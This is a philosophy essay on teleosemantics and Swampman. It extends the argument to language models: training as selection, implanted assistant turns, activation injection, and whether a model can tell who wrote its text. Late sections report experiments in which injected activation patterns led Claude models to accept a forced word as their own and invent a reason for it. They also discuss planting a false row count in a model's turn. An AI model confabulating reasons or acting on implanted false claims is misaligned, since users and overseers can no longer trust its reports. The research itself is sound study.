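Millikan and Neander, both writing in 1996, deny that Swampman would have thoughts. They compare belief with water. In 1700 people could recognize water by its look and taste, but nobody knew that it was H₂O. Many philosophers now think the word "water" already referred to whatever had the hidden nature of the stuff in rivers and lakes, so a different liquid with the same look and taste would not have been water. Millikan and Neander hold that belief also has a hidden nature, which is a kind of history. If they are right, the feeling that Swampman must have beliefs is no more reliable than the natural feeling in 1700 that water could have some other composition.

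Neander also explains why people have this feeling. In nature, anything as intricately organized as an eye results from some design process, such as natural selection, so people get used to inferring a function from the appearance of design. They keep doing so in an imaginary case where the inference fails.

Peter Schulte argues that belief differs from water in a way that undermines this reply. The composition of water explains the properties by which people recognize it, such as its boiling point. A history of selection doesn't seem to explain what a thinker can now do, since Swampman can do the same things without one. The fact that every actual thinker has such a history doesn't make it part of what belief is, just as covering 71 percent of the earth's surface isn't what makes a liquid water.

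Papineau replies that a hidden nature only has to explain why the same features occur together in different members of a kind. Swallows, bats and dragonflies that catch insects in flight all have sharp senses and can swoop, because natural selection put similar pressures on their ancestors. He thinks creatures that represent the world resemble one another for the same reason. This explains a pattern across species, but it doesn't explain why one particular creature runs out of a burning house, which was the functionalist's question about Swampman.

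Richmond (2025), in *What Really Lives in the Swamp*, agrees with Millikan that Swampman can't serve as an example of a creature with representations, but thinks the story can still test what explanations in cognitive science depend on. People with damage to one part of the cortex have trouble recognizing objects but can still reach out and grasp them, so researchers infer that grasping doesn't depend on that part. Similarly, we can imagine Davidson without his selection history and ask whether an explanation of his behaviour still works as well. If it does, the history was not contributing to the explanation.

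To resist this argument, a historical theorist has to find explanations that fail without the history. The best candidates are explanations that mention a malfunction, because a part can malfunction only if it has a function.

The comparison with water doesn't count against Ann's belief, because her brain has the ordinary history, but it does mean that the theorist can't treat her state as a belief just because it seems like one. If the lightning only disturbed her eyes and her brain then produced the state, her belief-forming mechanisms worked in something close to the Normal way, and she has a false belief about her bicycle. If the lightning set the connections in her brain directly, those mechanisms did not produce the state, and on a strict reading of Millikan's theory it may have no more content than the glacier's scratches.

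### Beliefs without content

Dan Ryder accepts that Swampman would have beliefs and desires, and denies only that they would be true or false. In *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, Ryder describes an imaginary machine that takes in a hat, makes a mould of it, shrinks the mould and fills it with plastic. The plastic model represents that particular hat because the hat was its *template* and the machine's job is to copy shapes. The model doesn't misrepresent the hat's colour, because copying colours isn't the machine's job. If the machine breaks down and produces a blob that happens to look like Elvis, the blob doesn't represent Elvis.

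On Ryder's theory, the cerebral cortex builds models by copying regularities, such as the way the properties of cats occur together. Davidson's mother served as the template for certain cells in his brain. The matching cells in Swampman's brain have no template, so they don't represent her or anyone else. They have the same structure, however, and Swampman can use it to get about in Davidson's house, much as someone might use a rock as a model of the house if it happened to have the right shape. Observers can therefore assign his states a "pragmatic" content, which helps them explain his behaviour.

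Ryder thinks that a state's present causal role makes it a belief or a desire. In the belief role, the brain's model responds to the senses and fills in missing information about how things are. In the desire role, it works out how things would have to be to satisfy the creature's needs, and guides action accordingly. Swampman's brain states would play both roles from the start.

This makes the historical theorist's conclusion less shocking, since psychologists could still use Swampman's beliefs and desires to explain what he does. But a belief that can't be true or false seems to lack something essential to belief. The argument also depends on a particular theory of the cortex, which Ryder acknowledges could be wrong.

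The lightning combined structures in Ann that bicycles and cellars had already helped to form. On Ryder's account, her state could therefore be about her bicycle even though the bicycle played no part in causing it. If the lightning had instead given her a new structure with no template, that structure would be like the Elvis blob.

### Limiting the theory to the actual world

Papineau used to dismiss the intuition that Swampman has thoughts, as Millikan and Neander do, but Sundt-Ohlsen's question led him to a different reply. He distinguished the everyday role of belief from the states that fill it. At that point he took the central claim of teleosemantics to be only that states with a selection history fill this role in the actual world. Other states might fill it in other possible worlds. Since Swampman doesn't exist, he could have thoughts without making the theory false.

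Papineau imagines someone dying of thirst in a desert who comes to a pool of clear, tasteless, drinkable liquid that isn't H₂O. The traveller would drink it gladly, but this is no evidence that water in our world isn't H₂O. In the same way, people would care about Swampman because he had states that filled the roles of belief and desire, whatever those states were.

Whether to call Swampman's states "beliefs" would then depend on what the word refers to. He has no beliefs if it always refers to the kind of state that fills the role in the actual world, even in discussions of imaginary cases, but he does have them if it refers to whatever would fill the role in the case under discussion. Papineau thought teleosemantics could leave this question open.

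David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, whose earlier objections Papineau was answering, argued in 2002 that his reply turns teleosemantics into a form of functionalism. The everyday role now determines what counts as a belief, and history is only a further fact about the states that actually fill that role. Schulte objects that the reply gives up the main aim of teleosemantics, which was to explain what makes a state about something. If a state could be about something without any selection history, the history isn't what makes it so. Papineau has since returned to the view that Swampman would represent nothing.

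Miguel Ángel Sebastián questions whether such creatures will always be imaginary. He describes Randoman, a being like Swampman, and argues that the laws of nature allow one to exist and that its existence isn't improbable enough to rule out. Papineau could set aside one or two such beings, as chemists might set aside a few rare molecules of heavy water. But he agreed that actual cases present "a real threat", and that enough of them would show that states with a selection history don't fill the belief role.

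### Actual cases

Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, argues that there have already been plenty of creatures in Swampman's position. Suppose a random mutation gives a primitive animal a new inner state, which occurs when a predator is near and makes the animal move away. The animal lives longer and passes the state on to many offspring. Teleosemantics implies that the state represents predators in the offspring, where it has a short history of selection, but represents nothing in the parent, which behaves in the same way. Representation must have begun with some such creature, even if by very small steps, and every later type of representation also first appeared in some creature.

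Peters mentions a related objection by Graham Macdonald. If the state represented nothing in the parent, representing predators can't be what helped the parent survive, and it is hard to see how selection could have favoured representation. A teleosemantic theorist can answer that selection favoured the useful link between the state and predators, and that the state came to represent predators as a result. The theorist can also deny that the parent represented anything. This is easier to accept than the same denial about Swampman, because few people have firm opinions about the inner states of so simple an animal.

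Porter's example is *functional tetrachromats*, living people born with four types of cone, the cells in the eye that make colour vision possible. Most people have three, so tetrachromats can represent a wider variety of colours. Porter argues that no selection process produced their additional colour states. Saying that these states represent nothing is much less plausible than saying so of Swampman's, since tetrachromats can talk about what they see.

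One possible answer is that the tetrachromats' colour states arise through selection among neural connections as the brain develops, a process Garson and Papineau discuss in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*. The states would then have a selection history. Porter points to some evidence that much of colour vision develops without such selection, but the question is open. A follower of Millikan could instead say that the visual system has the relational function of producing states that correspond to colours, and that new colour states inherit their functions from it, as the chameleon's brown skin does.

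Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson had also described a case closer to Ann's. Surgeons plan to replace a damaged part of a patient's brain with a silicon implant. Overnight, stray molecules happen to form a perfect replica of the implant, and the surgeons use the replica by mistake. It restores everything the patient had lost, so it would be absurd to complain about its origin. Papineau could reply that this "Swampimplant" is as imaginary as Swampman.

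Limiting a theory of content to the actual world may dispose of Swampman, but it gives no reason to ignore abnormally caused states that actually occur in normal minds. Drugs and seizures produce such states in people, and developers put implanted text into the contexts of language models. The theorist has to show that the history of the mechanism is enough to give these cases content, or accept that they have none.

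### Functions without a selection history

Other philosophers accept that the objection refutes historical theories, and look for functions that Swampman's parts could have. Bence Nanay proposes that a part of an organism has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. He applies this to the states that guide action most directly. To pick up a cup, a person needs a state that carries information about the cup's location, size and weight. The state represents these properties because carrying this information would contribute to the person's fitness. The same is true of Swampman when he reaches for a cup, so his state has content from the beginning.

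Timothy Schroeder bases functions on regulation, such as the body's control of its temperature. Hundertmark (2023) explains in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* that a regulating system registers whether it has reached a goal state, feeds the result back as input, and acts to reduce any difference. If a system regulates an inner state so that it corresponds to something in the world, the state's function is to correspond to that thing. Gualtiero Piccinini identifies functions with regular contributions to an organism's goals, which include survival, development, reproduction and helping others. What counts as regular may depend partly on earlier members of a population, so Piccinini's account reduces the role of history without removing it.

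Hundertmark argues that theories like Nanay's and Schroeder's face a dilemma because they rely on what a system *would* do. A sugar cube wrapped in plastic film won't dissolve in a glass of water, but it is still soluble because it would dissolve under standard conditions. A theory that appeals to dispositions must therefore specify the relevant conditions.

If the relevant conditions are the ones the organism is actually in, Schroeder's theory implies that a person's visual states lose their content whenever the person puts on a blindfold, because the visual system can then no longer correct its mistakes about what is in front of them. If only standard conditions count, the theory has to explain what makes them standard, and Hundertmark thinks the most plausible explanation appeals to past selection or design. Millikan had made a similar point about Amos the mouse. If Hundertmark is right,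 these theories either make content too easy to lose or depend on history after all.

A forum post with almost the same title as Ryder's paper, *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, describes another difficulty. Somewhere in a large enough universe, drifting gas particles will briefly spell out "1+1=2". If a structure that fits the facts has meaning however it arose, this pattern means something. One commenter answers that Swampman, unlike the gas, has mechanisms that produce and use his states. This is a reasonable way to distinguish the two cases, but it doesn't address Hundertmark's dilemma.

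On these theories it doesn't matter that lightning caused Ann's state. Nanay could say that it would help her if the state carried information about where her bicycle is, just as it would if she had formed the belief by looking. For Schroeder, it matters whether her brain would correct the state once she saw the empty cellar. If the lightning had also made the state impossible to correct, the state would probably represent nothing, but the same would be true of a state with an ordinary cause that can't be corrected.

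### Gaining content through interaction

Davidson thought that Swampman would need only time to acquire thoughts, and Lalor argues that he would need very little of it. Lalor agrees with teleosemantic theorists that a state has content only if there is a suitable causal reason why the structures behind it persist. But he thinks a single act can be enough, without evolution or a long course of learning.

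In Lalor's example, a man is about to wave away a fly when his accidental double appears in a nearby swamp and begins to make the same hand movement. If there is no fly near the double, he stops. If there is one, he follows it with his eyes and keeps waving, and feedback from what happens next reinforces the brain states controlling his behaviour. Those states now persist partly because of how they have dealt with a fly, and Lalor holds that this makes them about flies.

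Swampman acquires other contents one at a time. When he looks at a tree and its edges come into focus, he gains states that represent edges. His apparent wish to climb a beech comes to be about beeches once he starts getting useful information from a passer-by or an encyclopedia. If something moved him from planet to planet so fast that he never finished perceiving anything, none of his states would have content.

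Lalor considers a faster process, in which Swampman's contact with his surroundings would give all his states content at once. Lalor rejects it because Swampman could then think about the politician Pat Buchanan without ever having heard of him.

Millikan and Neander doubt that Swampman could learn anything. They think learning has to start from basic perceptual states, which get their content from evolution, so Swampman could manage only "replica-learning". Lalor answers that they give evolution a special status without good reason, since feedback can also explain why a structure persists.

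It is harder to explain how feedback determines what a state is about. A few seconds with a fly would reinforce a state that responds to flies, but also one that responds to any small, dark, moving thing. This is the disjunction problem again, and Swampman has no evolved functions to help solve it. Lalor's account also implies that Swampman's states have no content at first, so it won't satisfy anyone who thinks he has thoughts from the moment he appears.

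Michael Tye suggested in 1998 that Swampman's states come to represent whatever they track while he is functioning well in his surroundings. Peters objects with the example of an animal that always flees from a harmless, slithery creature. Fleeing wastes energy, so the state that causes it doesn't help the animal function well and, on Tye's proposal, presumably represents nothing. If the creatures then caught a disease deadly to the animal, the state would begin to represent them, although the animal would behave as before. Lalor can avoid this result because, on his account, a change in the world affects a state's content only if it changes the feedback.

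Unlike Swampman, Ann doesn't have to wait for her new state to gain content. She has spent years using her ideas of bicycles and cellars and getting feedback on them. On Lalor's account, the new state can get its content from that history, so it can be false before she reaches the cellar stairs. If the lightning had instead given her an apparent wish to climb a beech, and she had never come across or heard of beeches, that state would have no content until she began to look for a beech.

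## Whether a model's training gives content to text it did not write

Ann had spent years dealing with bicycles and cellars before the lightning struck. A language model with an implanted sentence in its turn has no such experience, but it does have a training history. If training gives the model's mechanisms functions, a teleosemantic theorist can treat the sentence as odd input to a system with a normal past. Otherwise, on that theory, the model's states lack content just as Swampman's do, regardless of who wrote the sentence.

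### The vector grounding problem

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols inside a computer could have meanings of their own, not just the meanings people read into them. Someone who knows no Chinese, with only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, can look up word after word without learning what any of them stands for. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) raise the same problem for language models, which compute with lists of numbers, or vectors, instead of symbols. They ask whether a model trained only on text can have states that are about uranium or rainstorms, and set aside whether the model understands anything or has a mind.

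The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) argues that a model's internal state can be about something if it meets two conditions taken from teleosemantics. The state must carry information about the thing, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

They think models meet the condition about information fairly easily, because people wrote the training text and what they wrote depended on the world. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and can think about it only because others have told them of it, and models rely on the same kind of chain. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, raises the difficulty that people often write about things that are absent, imaginary or merely possible, so a word is a poor sign that the thing it stands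 for is present. This matters less for lasting facts, such as which city is the capital of Poland, than for passing events.

The selection condition is harder to meet because it is unclear whether training is a kind of selection and, if so, what it selects for.

### Whether gradient descent is selection

In the first stage of training, *pretraining*, the model reads text and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its *loss* on a passage is high if it gave low probabilities to the tokens that actually came next:

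L(w) = −Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; w)

*Gradient descent* then changes all the weights *w* slightly, in the direction that reduces the loss fastest:

w ← w − η ∇L(w)

Here ∇L(w) is the rate at which the loss rises with each weight, and η sets the step size. The program repeats this step over an enormous body of text.

Natural selection works on a population whose members differ, and the more successful ones leave more copies, whereas gradient descent adjusts a single network without copying anything. Millikan's definition of a proper function therefore seems to exclude what gradient descent produces, because a thing with such a function must be a copy of earlier things that did the same job.

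Other historical theories don't require copies. In Shea's theory, learning from feedback can play the same role as evolution, since a rat that repeats whatever brought it food keeps some habits and loses others without copying anything. Williams applies this idea to language models. Training strengthens some of a model's dispositions and weakens others because of their results, and those results determine what counts as success for the model. Garson and Papineau's account of how brain connections acquire functions also extends to a network's weights.

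The comparison has a weakness because a gradient only predicts which changes will help. An update might move a weight from 0.30 to 0.31 because 0.31 is predicted to do better, but no network with that value has been run yet. The new value is like a fresh mutation, which has no function when it first appears. But the next update is calculated from how the network performs with the new value, and later updates tend to reverse harmful changes. By the end of training, the weights are arranged as they are because very similar arrangements did well on earlier text. The objection therefore applies more to the last few adjustments than to the network as a whole.

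*Reinforcement learning*, which usually comes later, is closer to selection. In a simple version, the model writes several answers *y* to a question *x*, and a person or a program scores them. The update makes an answer more likely if its score *r* is above the average *b*, and less likely if it is below:

w ← w + η (r − b) ∇ log P(y | x; w)

Here the variants exist, and compete, before any of them gains strength.

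Companies also train several versions of a network, drop those that test badly, and copy the best one's weights onto many machines. The network that answers a user is therefore a copy of one that did well, as Millikan's definition requires. But one small internal state will rarely determine which version a company picks, so most of the functions of such states would have to come from the training itself.

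Someone could also object that this view assigns functions too easily. Coelho Mollo and Millière restated their argument in a 2026 blog post, and a reader, Wojciech Kryszak, commented that engineers tune the controllers of ordinary machines until they work, so a controller's states would seem to qualify too. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this result, because they think that many simple organisms have states with content and that content can exist without understanding or consciousness.

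### Whether predicting text is the only function

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, so perhaps it gives the model's states only the function of tracking which words tend to follow which, and no function that concerns the world. Grindrod (2024) reports in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that the philosopher Patrick Butlin drew a sceptical conclusion from this in 2021, though he has since modified his position. In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) considers the objection that filling in missing words is a model's proper function, but concludes that models do have referential semantics.

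Williams illustrates the difference with an invented case in which Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news spreads slowly and most people keep writing that the capital is Warsaw. A model that answers "Warsaw" is right if its task is to predict what people write, but wrong if its task is to name the capital. Pretraining never penalizes a likely word for being false, but people who score a model's answers for honesty and helpfulness do mark answers down for being false. Williams concludes that pretraining alone gives a model the task of producing probable text, and that later training on people's scores can give it the task of producing true answers.

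Coelho Mollo and Millière reach a similar conclusion by distinguishing a model's *proximate* function, predicting the next token, from the *ultimate* functions that this prediction serves. In their example, judges compare pairs of answers for factual accuracy alone, and an update makes the better answer in each pair more likely. Internal states survive this process because they carry information about the world, and they keep this function even if the model still makes many mistakes.

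Grindrod finds it odd that a procedure as minor as later training should determine whether there is any content. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, was already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive is separate from having contentful states, since simple animals can have such states and a complex system might have none. They also note in their 2026 post that later training has become increasingly central to what models can do, which weakens the premise that it is minor.

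Cojocariu, in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that training selects models for linguistic adequacy, and that the models borrow their link to the world from human raters. Raters reward what they believe, so training will strengthen any mistake they all share. Human feedback is therefore an imperfect guide to the truth, but a bee's dance also keeps its meaning when a few bees succeed by luck. If most of the rewarded answers were rewarded because they were true, truth still helps explain what training selected. Developers also use tasks that a program can check, for instance by running the model's code, and those results don't depend on a rater's opinion.

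A subtler alternative is that the state might track which answer will pass the check, which differs from the true answer only when the check is faulty. The frog case raises the same problem, because the frog's state might track flies or just small, dark, moving things. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow for something similar when they suggest that a model's content may be "alien", tracking what matters for prediction or reward without matching human concepts.

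They also argue, more tentatively, that pretraining can sometimes produce content on its own. People can describe one situation in many ways, so a model may predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorizing the descriptions. Their main evidence is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only to predict moves in recorded games of the board game Othello. It developed internal patterns that marked each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". When researchers changed one square from "yours" to "mine" inside the model, its predictions changed to fit the altered board. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) also uses board states as an example of what models come to represent as they learn their task.

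Othello has a fixed set of pieces and strict rules, while ordinary text has neither. Grindrod points out that a model could learn to predict a sophisticated language whose words stood for nothing. Successful prediction therefore doesn't guarantee content, but this leaves open whether a model's predictions reflect the world when the text does depend on it.

Williams proposes a test that could help decide this. "Australia" may well occur more often near "Sydney" than near "Canberra". An experimenter could therefore push a model's internal arrangement of countries and cities towards the facts about capitals, or towards how often the names occur together in text, and see which improves its performance more. Williams cites a 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which moving a model's state away from a city's real coordinates made it worse at naming the city's country. But they tested only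 one of the two arrangements, and they scored the answers for truth. Williams thinks they should have scored them on probability, because the models had learned only to predict text.

For models that people or programs have scored for accuracy, there is therefore good evidence that training gives some states functions concerning the world, but for models with only pretraining, the evidence is good only in a few narrow domains.

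### Other people's text as a Normal condition

These arguments concern what a model's states represent in general. Applying them to implanted text requires a further inference, which starts from who wrote the text the model processed as training shaped its mechanisms.

People wrote nearly all the text used in pretraining, and the model never builds on its own guesses there. If it predicts "dog" and the book has "cat", it predicts the following word from "cat". Pretraining therefore shaped the model's mechanisms only on words the model had not produced. An implanted sentence is the usual kind of input for these mechanisms, while the model's own output is a new kind.

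But a Normal condition must help explain past successes, and the fact that someone else wrote the text doesn't. The better explanation is that writers' words depended on one another, and on the world, in regular ways. A developer who makes up the figure 412 breaks part of this pattern, as liars do, but pretraining text already contains many lies, mistakes and stories. A model can learn from such text that people who report a count usually stick to it, even when nobody counted anything.

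*Supervised fine-tuning* teaches the model to act as an assistant by having it predict the replies in sample conversations. People or other models write most of these replies. If a sample has three assistant turns, the model learns to produce the third from a context that already contains two turns marked as the assistant's but written by someone else. The model therefore first learns to handle the marker that opens an assistant turn from words it didn't write.

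A model's own words become common in its training only during reinforcement learning, when it may read dozens of its earlier messages in a long task. Even then, a conversation may begin with assistant turns that another model wrote in advance.

| Stage | Who wrote the assistant's earlier words | What the training rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Other people, where the text has an assistant at all | A high probability for the actual next token |
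| Supervised fine-tuning | Mostly demonstrators or other models | A high probability for the sample reply |
| Reinforcement learning | Mostly the model itself | A high score from a person or a program |

Unlike Swampman, a prefilled model has a past, and for most of that past it was continuing text that others had begun.

### When the assistant's words are the model's own

If "the assistant's words are mine" ever became a Normal condition, it probably did so in reinforcement learning. The condition usually held there, but to count as Normal it must also explain why the model succeeded. One test is whether the model would have done as well if somebody else had written the same words, and usually it would have. For example, if the model opened a file, noted the number of rows and later divided by that number, the answer came out right because the note was accurate, and it would have come out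 right whoever had written the note.

Authorship would matter more to a habit of checking. Suppose a model often makes mistakes in long sums but rarely in spelling, and reinforcement learning has taught it to recheck the sums in its earlier turns but not the spelling. This habit works because the writer of those turns has the same weaknesses as the model. It would work badly on turns by someone who was excellent at arithmetic but often made typos. The model's authorship is therefore a Normal condition for this habit.

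When the condition fails, the result depends on whether anything in the model represents that condition. A bee's dance in smoky air doesn't misrepresent the air, and the checking habit could likewise work badly on an implanted turn without the model misrepresenting who wrote it. To misrepresent authorship, the model would need an internal state that varies with authorship and later mechanisms that had come to rely on that state. An implanted sentence that produced this state would make the model falsely represent itself as the author. Experimenters have looked for such states.

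Neither result removes the content of "412". A theorist who says the figure means nothing to the model would have to claim that the mechanisms were not working in even an approximately Normal way. But the mechanisms process an implanted sentence exactly as they process an identical sentence the model wrote, and they acquired most of their abilities through training on text written by others. The theorist would have to count authorship as part of how the mechanisms work, and nothing in the first two stages of training supports that.

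A model's function might instead come from outside training. *Making AI Intelligible* lists three possible sources of an AI system's purpose without choosing between them: the intentions of its designers, whatever promotes the system's own survival, and the goals of the humans and the system taken as a whole. If designers' intentions determine the purpose, implanted turns look ordinary for Claude, since Anthropic tells developers that earlier assistant messages need not come from it. If survival does, the answer is probably the same, because companies keep a model in service partly for its usefulness to developers, some of whom write its turns for it. The answer is less clear on the third option, because a developer who inserts a false row count may be working against the user, and both are part of the whole whose goals are in question.

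### What the 412 rows represent after training

The beaver's splash got its content from what had to be true for other beavers to benefit by diving. We can apply the same method to the state that the sentence about 412 rows produces. This is an inference from the theories, and it assumes a plausible training history that no company has documented in such detail.

Suppose that during reinforcement learning the model worked on many data files. It counted rows, wrote the counts into its turns and used them later, and a program compared its final answers with the correct ones. The mechanisms that used the counts earned rewards when the counts matched the files. This gives the mapping rule:

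state with number *n*, concerning file *f* → *f* has *n* rows

The implanted sentence puts the model in the state that represents 412 rows, but the file has 398, so the state is false. When the user asks for an average, the model gets it wrong, which is the kind of failure the theory predicts from a false representation. The verdict is the same for the duplicate in which the model wrote the number itself, because the rule doesn't depend on who wrote it.

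The state may mean something different in a model with only pretraining. During pretraining, the mechanisms that retained a number succeeded when the rest of the document used the same number, whether or not it was correct. The state may therefore mean only that the document gives the count as 412. In that case the state is accurate, and the model would print a false answer without being in a false state. But if the argument from Othello-GPT extends to ordinary reports, this model's state could also be about the file.

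Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an imaginary case, *Lucky Pre-Training*, in which one model goes through pretraining and all the later stages, while another goes only through pretraining but by coincidence ends up with exactly the same weights. They hold that the second model's states have only the content that pretraining can supply. If that content doesn't extend to row counts, the two models will always give identical answers about the file, but only the first will be wrong about it. A teleosemantic theorist has to accept this result, just as they have to accept that Swampman's and Davidson's mental states differ in content. A functionalist would take it as a reason to reject the theory.

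The sentence also says that the model did the counting. The relevant mechanism controls whether the model opens the file again. In training, skipping this step saved effort and did no harm if someone, even another model, had already counted the rows correctly. So training gives the state the content that the rows have been properly counted, and perhaps nothing about who counted them. That content is false if the sentence was implanted and nobody counted the rows, but true if another model counted them and the software then passed the conversation on, although the "I" in the transcript suggests the wrong counter.

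All this assumes that the model's state represents the file as having 412 rows. The model could instead represent "file" and "412" together without connecting them in this way, as a person can think of Paris and of rain without thinking that it is raining in Paris. Cappelen and Dever suggest in *Making AI Intelligible* that a mental act ascribes a property to a thing because it has the function of leading to judgements that guide action. By this standard, the model's state ascribes 412 rows to the file if training kept states of its kind because they guided later calculations and decisions, but not if they only helped to make "412" a likely next word.

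### Patterns injected into the model

Activation injection bypasses the reading of text, so the argument that the model's mechanisms are working as usual doesn't fully apply. The origin of the injected pattern then matters.

A researcher can copy a pattern from the model's own activity. Williams describes a study by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick of how models name capital cities. When a model answered a question about Poland, it added a particular vector to its current state at certain layers, which changed its provisional answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the experimenters added this vector in other contexts, it tended to have the same effect, changing "China" to "Beijing" and "Somalia" to "Mogadishu", though it had no effect in 37 percent of cases.

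Suppose a researcher records a model's activity just after it has counted 412 rows in one file, then adds that pattern to a conversation about a file with 398. Neander and Shea explain content by the history of a type of state, and this type has the right history, so they could say that the added state is false. On Millikan's theory, a state can get a function from the mechanism that produced it or from what it was copied from. The added pattern has no function of the first kind, since neither the model's counting mechanisms nor its reading mechanisms produced it in this conversation. But it is a copy of a pattern they did produce, and the researcher copied it because of what such patterns do, so it is more like a photocopied sentence than like the connections that lightning made in Ann's brain, which were not copied from anything.

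Similarly, if the Othello model's pattern for a square has the function of tracking that square, the edit made the model misrepresent the board.

However, a copied pattern may not amount to a whole claim. If it only makes the number 412 more prominent, it doesn't represent the file as having any particular length, and it is neither true nor false. Finding that the model now tends to mention 412 therefore doesn't yet show that the model misrepresents the file's length.

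A pattern of random numbers is a different matter. If a layer's activity consists of *d* numbers, the part of a random pattern that lies along any one chosen direction is typically about

1 / √d

of the pattern's length. With 10,000 numbers this is one percent. The pattern therefore pushes slightly on everything that the model has learned to register, and strongly on nothing in particular. No earlier use has given it a function and no mapping rule covers it, so it represents nothing. If the model's answers get worse, it has suffered interference, as a radio does in a thunderstorm.

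The effects of a random pattern can still have content. A large enough disturbance may push a later layer into a state that training did shape, such as the one that normally follows a count of 412 rows. Ordinary mechanisms have then produced this state from bad input, as they do in an optical illusion, and the state can be false even though the random pattern had no content.

The random numbers could, by a remote chance, match the copied pattern exactly. On Millikan's theory, the match would probably be like the scratches that look like the word "green", because it wasn't copied from anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière would more likely compare it to a cell in the visual cortex whose function is to detect edges. They say such a cell misrepresents when it fires with no edge present, and they make no exception for accidental firing. The verdicts differ because Millikan traces the individual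 pattern back to earlier ones, whereas the comparison with the cell relies on the history of the part of the system where the pattern occurs. A network has either kind of history only because somebody trained it.

### A network whose weights arose by chance

Coelho Mollo and Millière's *Swamp LLM* has neither. It has never seen any data, but the random numbers it starts with happen to be exactly the weights of a trained model, as on the disk that a faulty machine filled by accident. The chance of this is far smaller than the chance that a model will write a given implanted sentence by itself. For a small network of a billion weights, each stored as 16 random binary digits, it is

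2^(−16,000,000,000), or about 1 in 10^4,800,000,000

They conclude that the untrained model's states are not about anything, because those states have had no causal connection with the world and no selection has given them functions. So nothing makes some of its answers successes and others failures, although people would find them as sensible as the trained model's.

The untrained model is the full counterpart of Swampman. Suppose a developer puts the sentence about 412 rows into its context. The sentence keeps its meaning, because the developer's words have their history, and the model will answer "412" just as its trained twin does. On this theory, the trained model is wrong about the file, but the untrained model only behaves as if it were wrong, because its internal state is neither true nor false.

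The untrained model's answer is harder to classify, though Grindrod's theory helps. Grindrod doubts that models have contentful mental states but argues that their words are meaningful. For this purpose Grindrod adopts Millikan's account of language, on which a word gets its meaning from the earlier uses it descends from, and the speaker needn't have any particular thought. Pretraining makes a model sensitive to how people have used a word and for what purposes, so those past uses help explain why the model produces it. They hardly explain the output of a crude program that chooses each word from the previous word alone.

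Past uses of the word "rows" did not shape the untrained network's weights. If it writes "It has 412 rows", its command of English is a coincidence, like a sentence that ants trace in sand. But 412 appears in the answer because the developer typed it, and "rows" may appear for the same reason. So although the network has no words of its own, its answer partly copies meaningful ones.

Coelho Mollo and Millière add that even brief further training would begin to give the untrained model's states functions. As with Lalor's Swampman, the functions would presumably come a few at a time. Practice at counting rows in files could make its states for row counts correct or incorrect depending on the files, while its states concerning Poland still had no content. An implanted row count could then make the model wrong about a file before any implanted claim about Warsaw could make it wrong about Poland.

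## Whether a model's internal state shows who wrote the text

Identical tokens put a model in the same internal state whoever wrote them, so that state can't depend on authorship alone. But developers seldom implant exactly what the model would have written. Their text may differ in topic, opinion or style, and the model could detect the difference and use it as evidence that someone else wrote the text.

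### A word forced into Claude's reply

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. The experimenter then filled in a randomly chosen word, such as "bread", as the model's reply, and asked whether the model had meant to say that or had said it by accident. The models typically answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

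A model could reach this answer by going back to the sentence and working out what it would have said, or by consulting something left over from its first reading, such as a prediction of its own reply. Lindsey used activation injection to test whether this earlier activity mattered. He recorded the model's activity just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activity for other words, which left a pattern typical of a model about to talk about bread. He then added this pattern to the model's activity while it read the sentence, before the forced word appeared. Claude Opus 4.1 now often accepted "bread" as intended and made up a reason why the word had come to mind.

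Lindsey repeated the test with 50 random pairs of a sentence and a word, and another Claude model counted how often the reply called the word an accident. Injecting the pattern for the forced word reduced these replies more than injecting the pattern for an unrelated word, so the effect wasn't due simply to a disturbance in the model's activity. There was no similar reduction when the matching pattern was injected after the forced word, during the question about whether it was an accident. The pattern's presence while the model judged the word was therefore not enough to produce the effect. Lindsey also measured how well the model could copy out the sentence, to check that the injection had not simply replaced what it read.

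The effect was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and smaller in most other Claude models. It was strongest when the injection was slightly past the middle of the network. In other experiments, Opus 4.1 detected injected concepts best when they entered about two thirds of the way through, but injections there did not affect whether it accepted the forced word, so the two abilities probably depend on different mechanisms.

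The model's answer therefore depends partly on its activity before the word appeared. The model may be consulting a stored intention, or the injection may have changed how it understood the sentence, so that working out a reply afresh would also have led to "bread". The second explanation is possible even if the model could copy the sentence correctly. On either explanation, the injection changed a correct answer about the conversation history into a false one without changing the history itself, since the experimenter had supplied "bread" in every case.

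### Surprise and entropy

Models also react to mismatched text when nobody asks them about it. The simplest measure of a mismatch is *surprise*. If a model gave a token the probability *p* before reading it, the surprise of that token is

S = −ln p

The *entropy* of the model's prediction is the average surprise it should expect, and it measures how uncertain the model is about the next token:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

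If the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, its entropy is about 0.33 nats. The surprise would be 0.11 nats if the likely token came next and 2.30 if the unlikely one did. A model that is certain of the next token has an entropy of zero.

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had five openly published chat models answer the same 20 prompts. They then gave every answer to every model and measured the model's entropy at each token. Each model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. Unusually predictable text from one model can't explain this, because the other models were less certain when reading that text than when reading their own.

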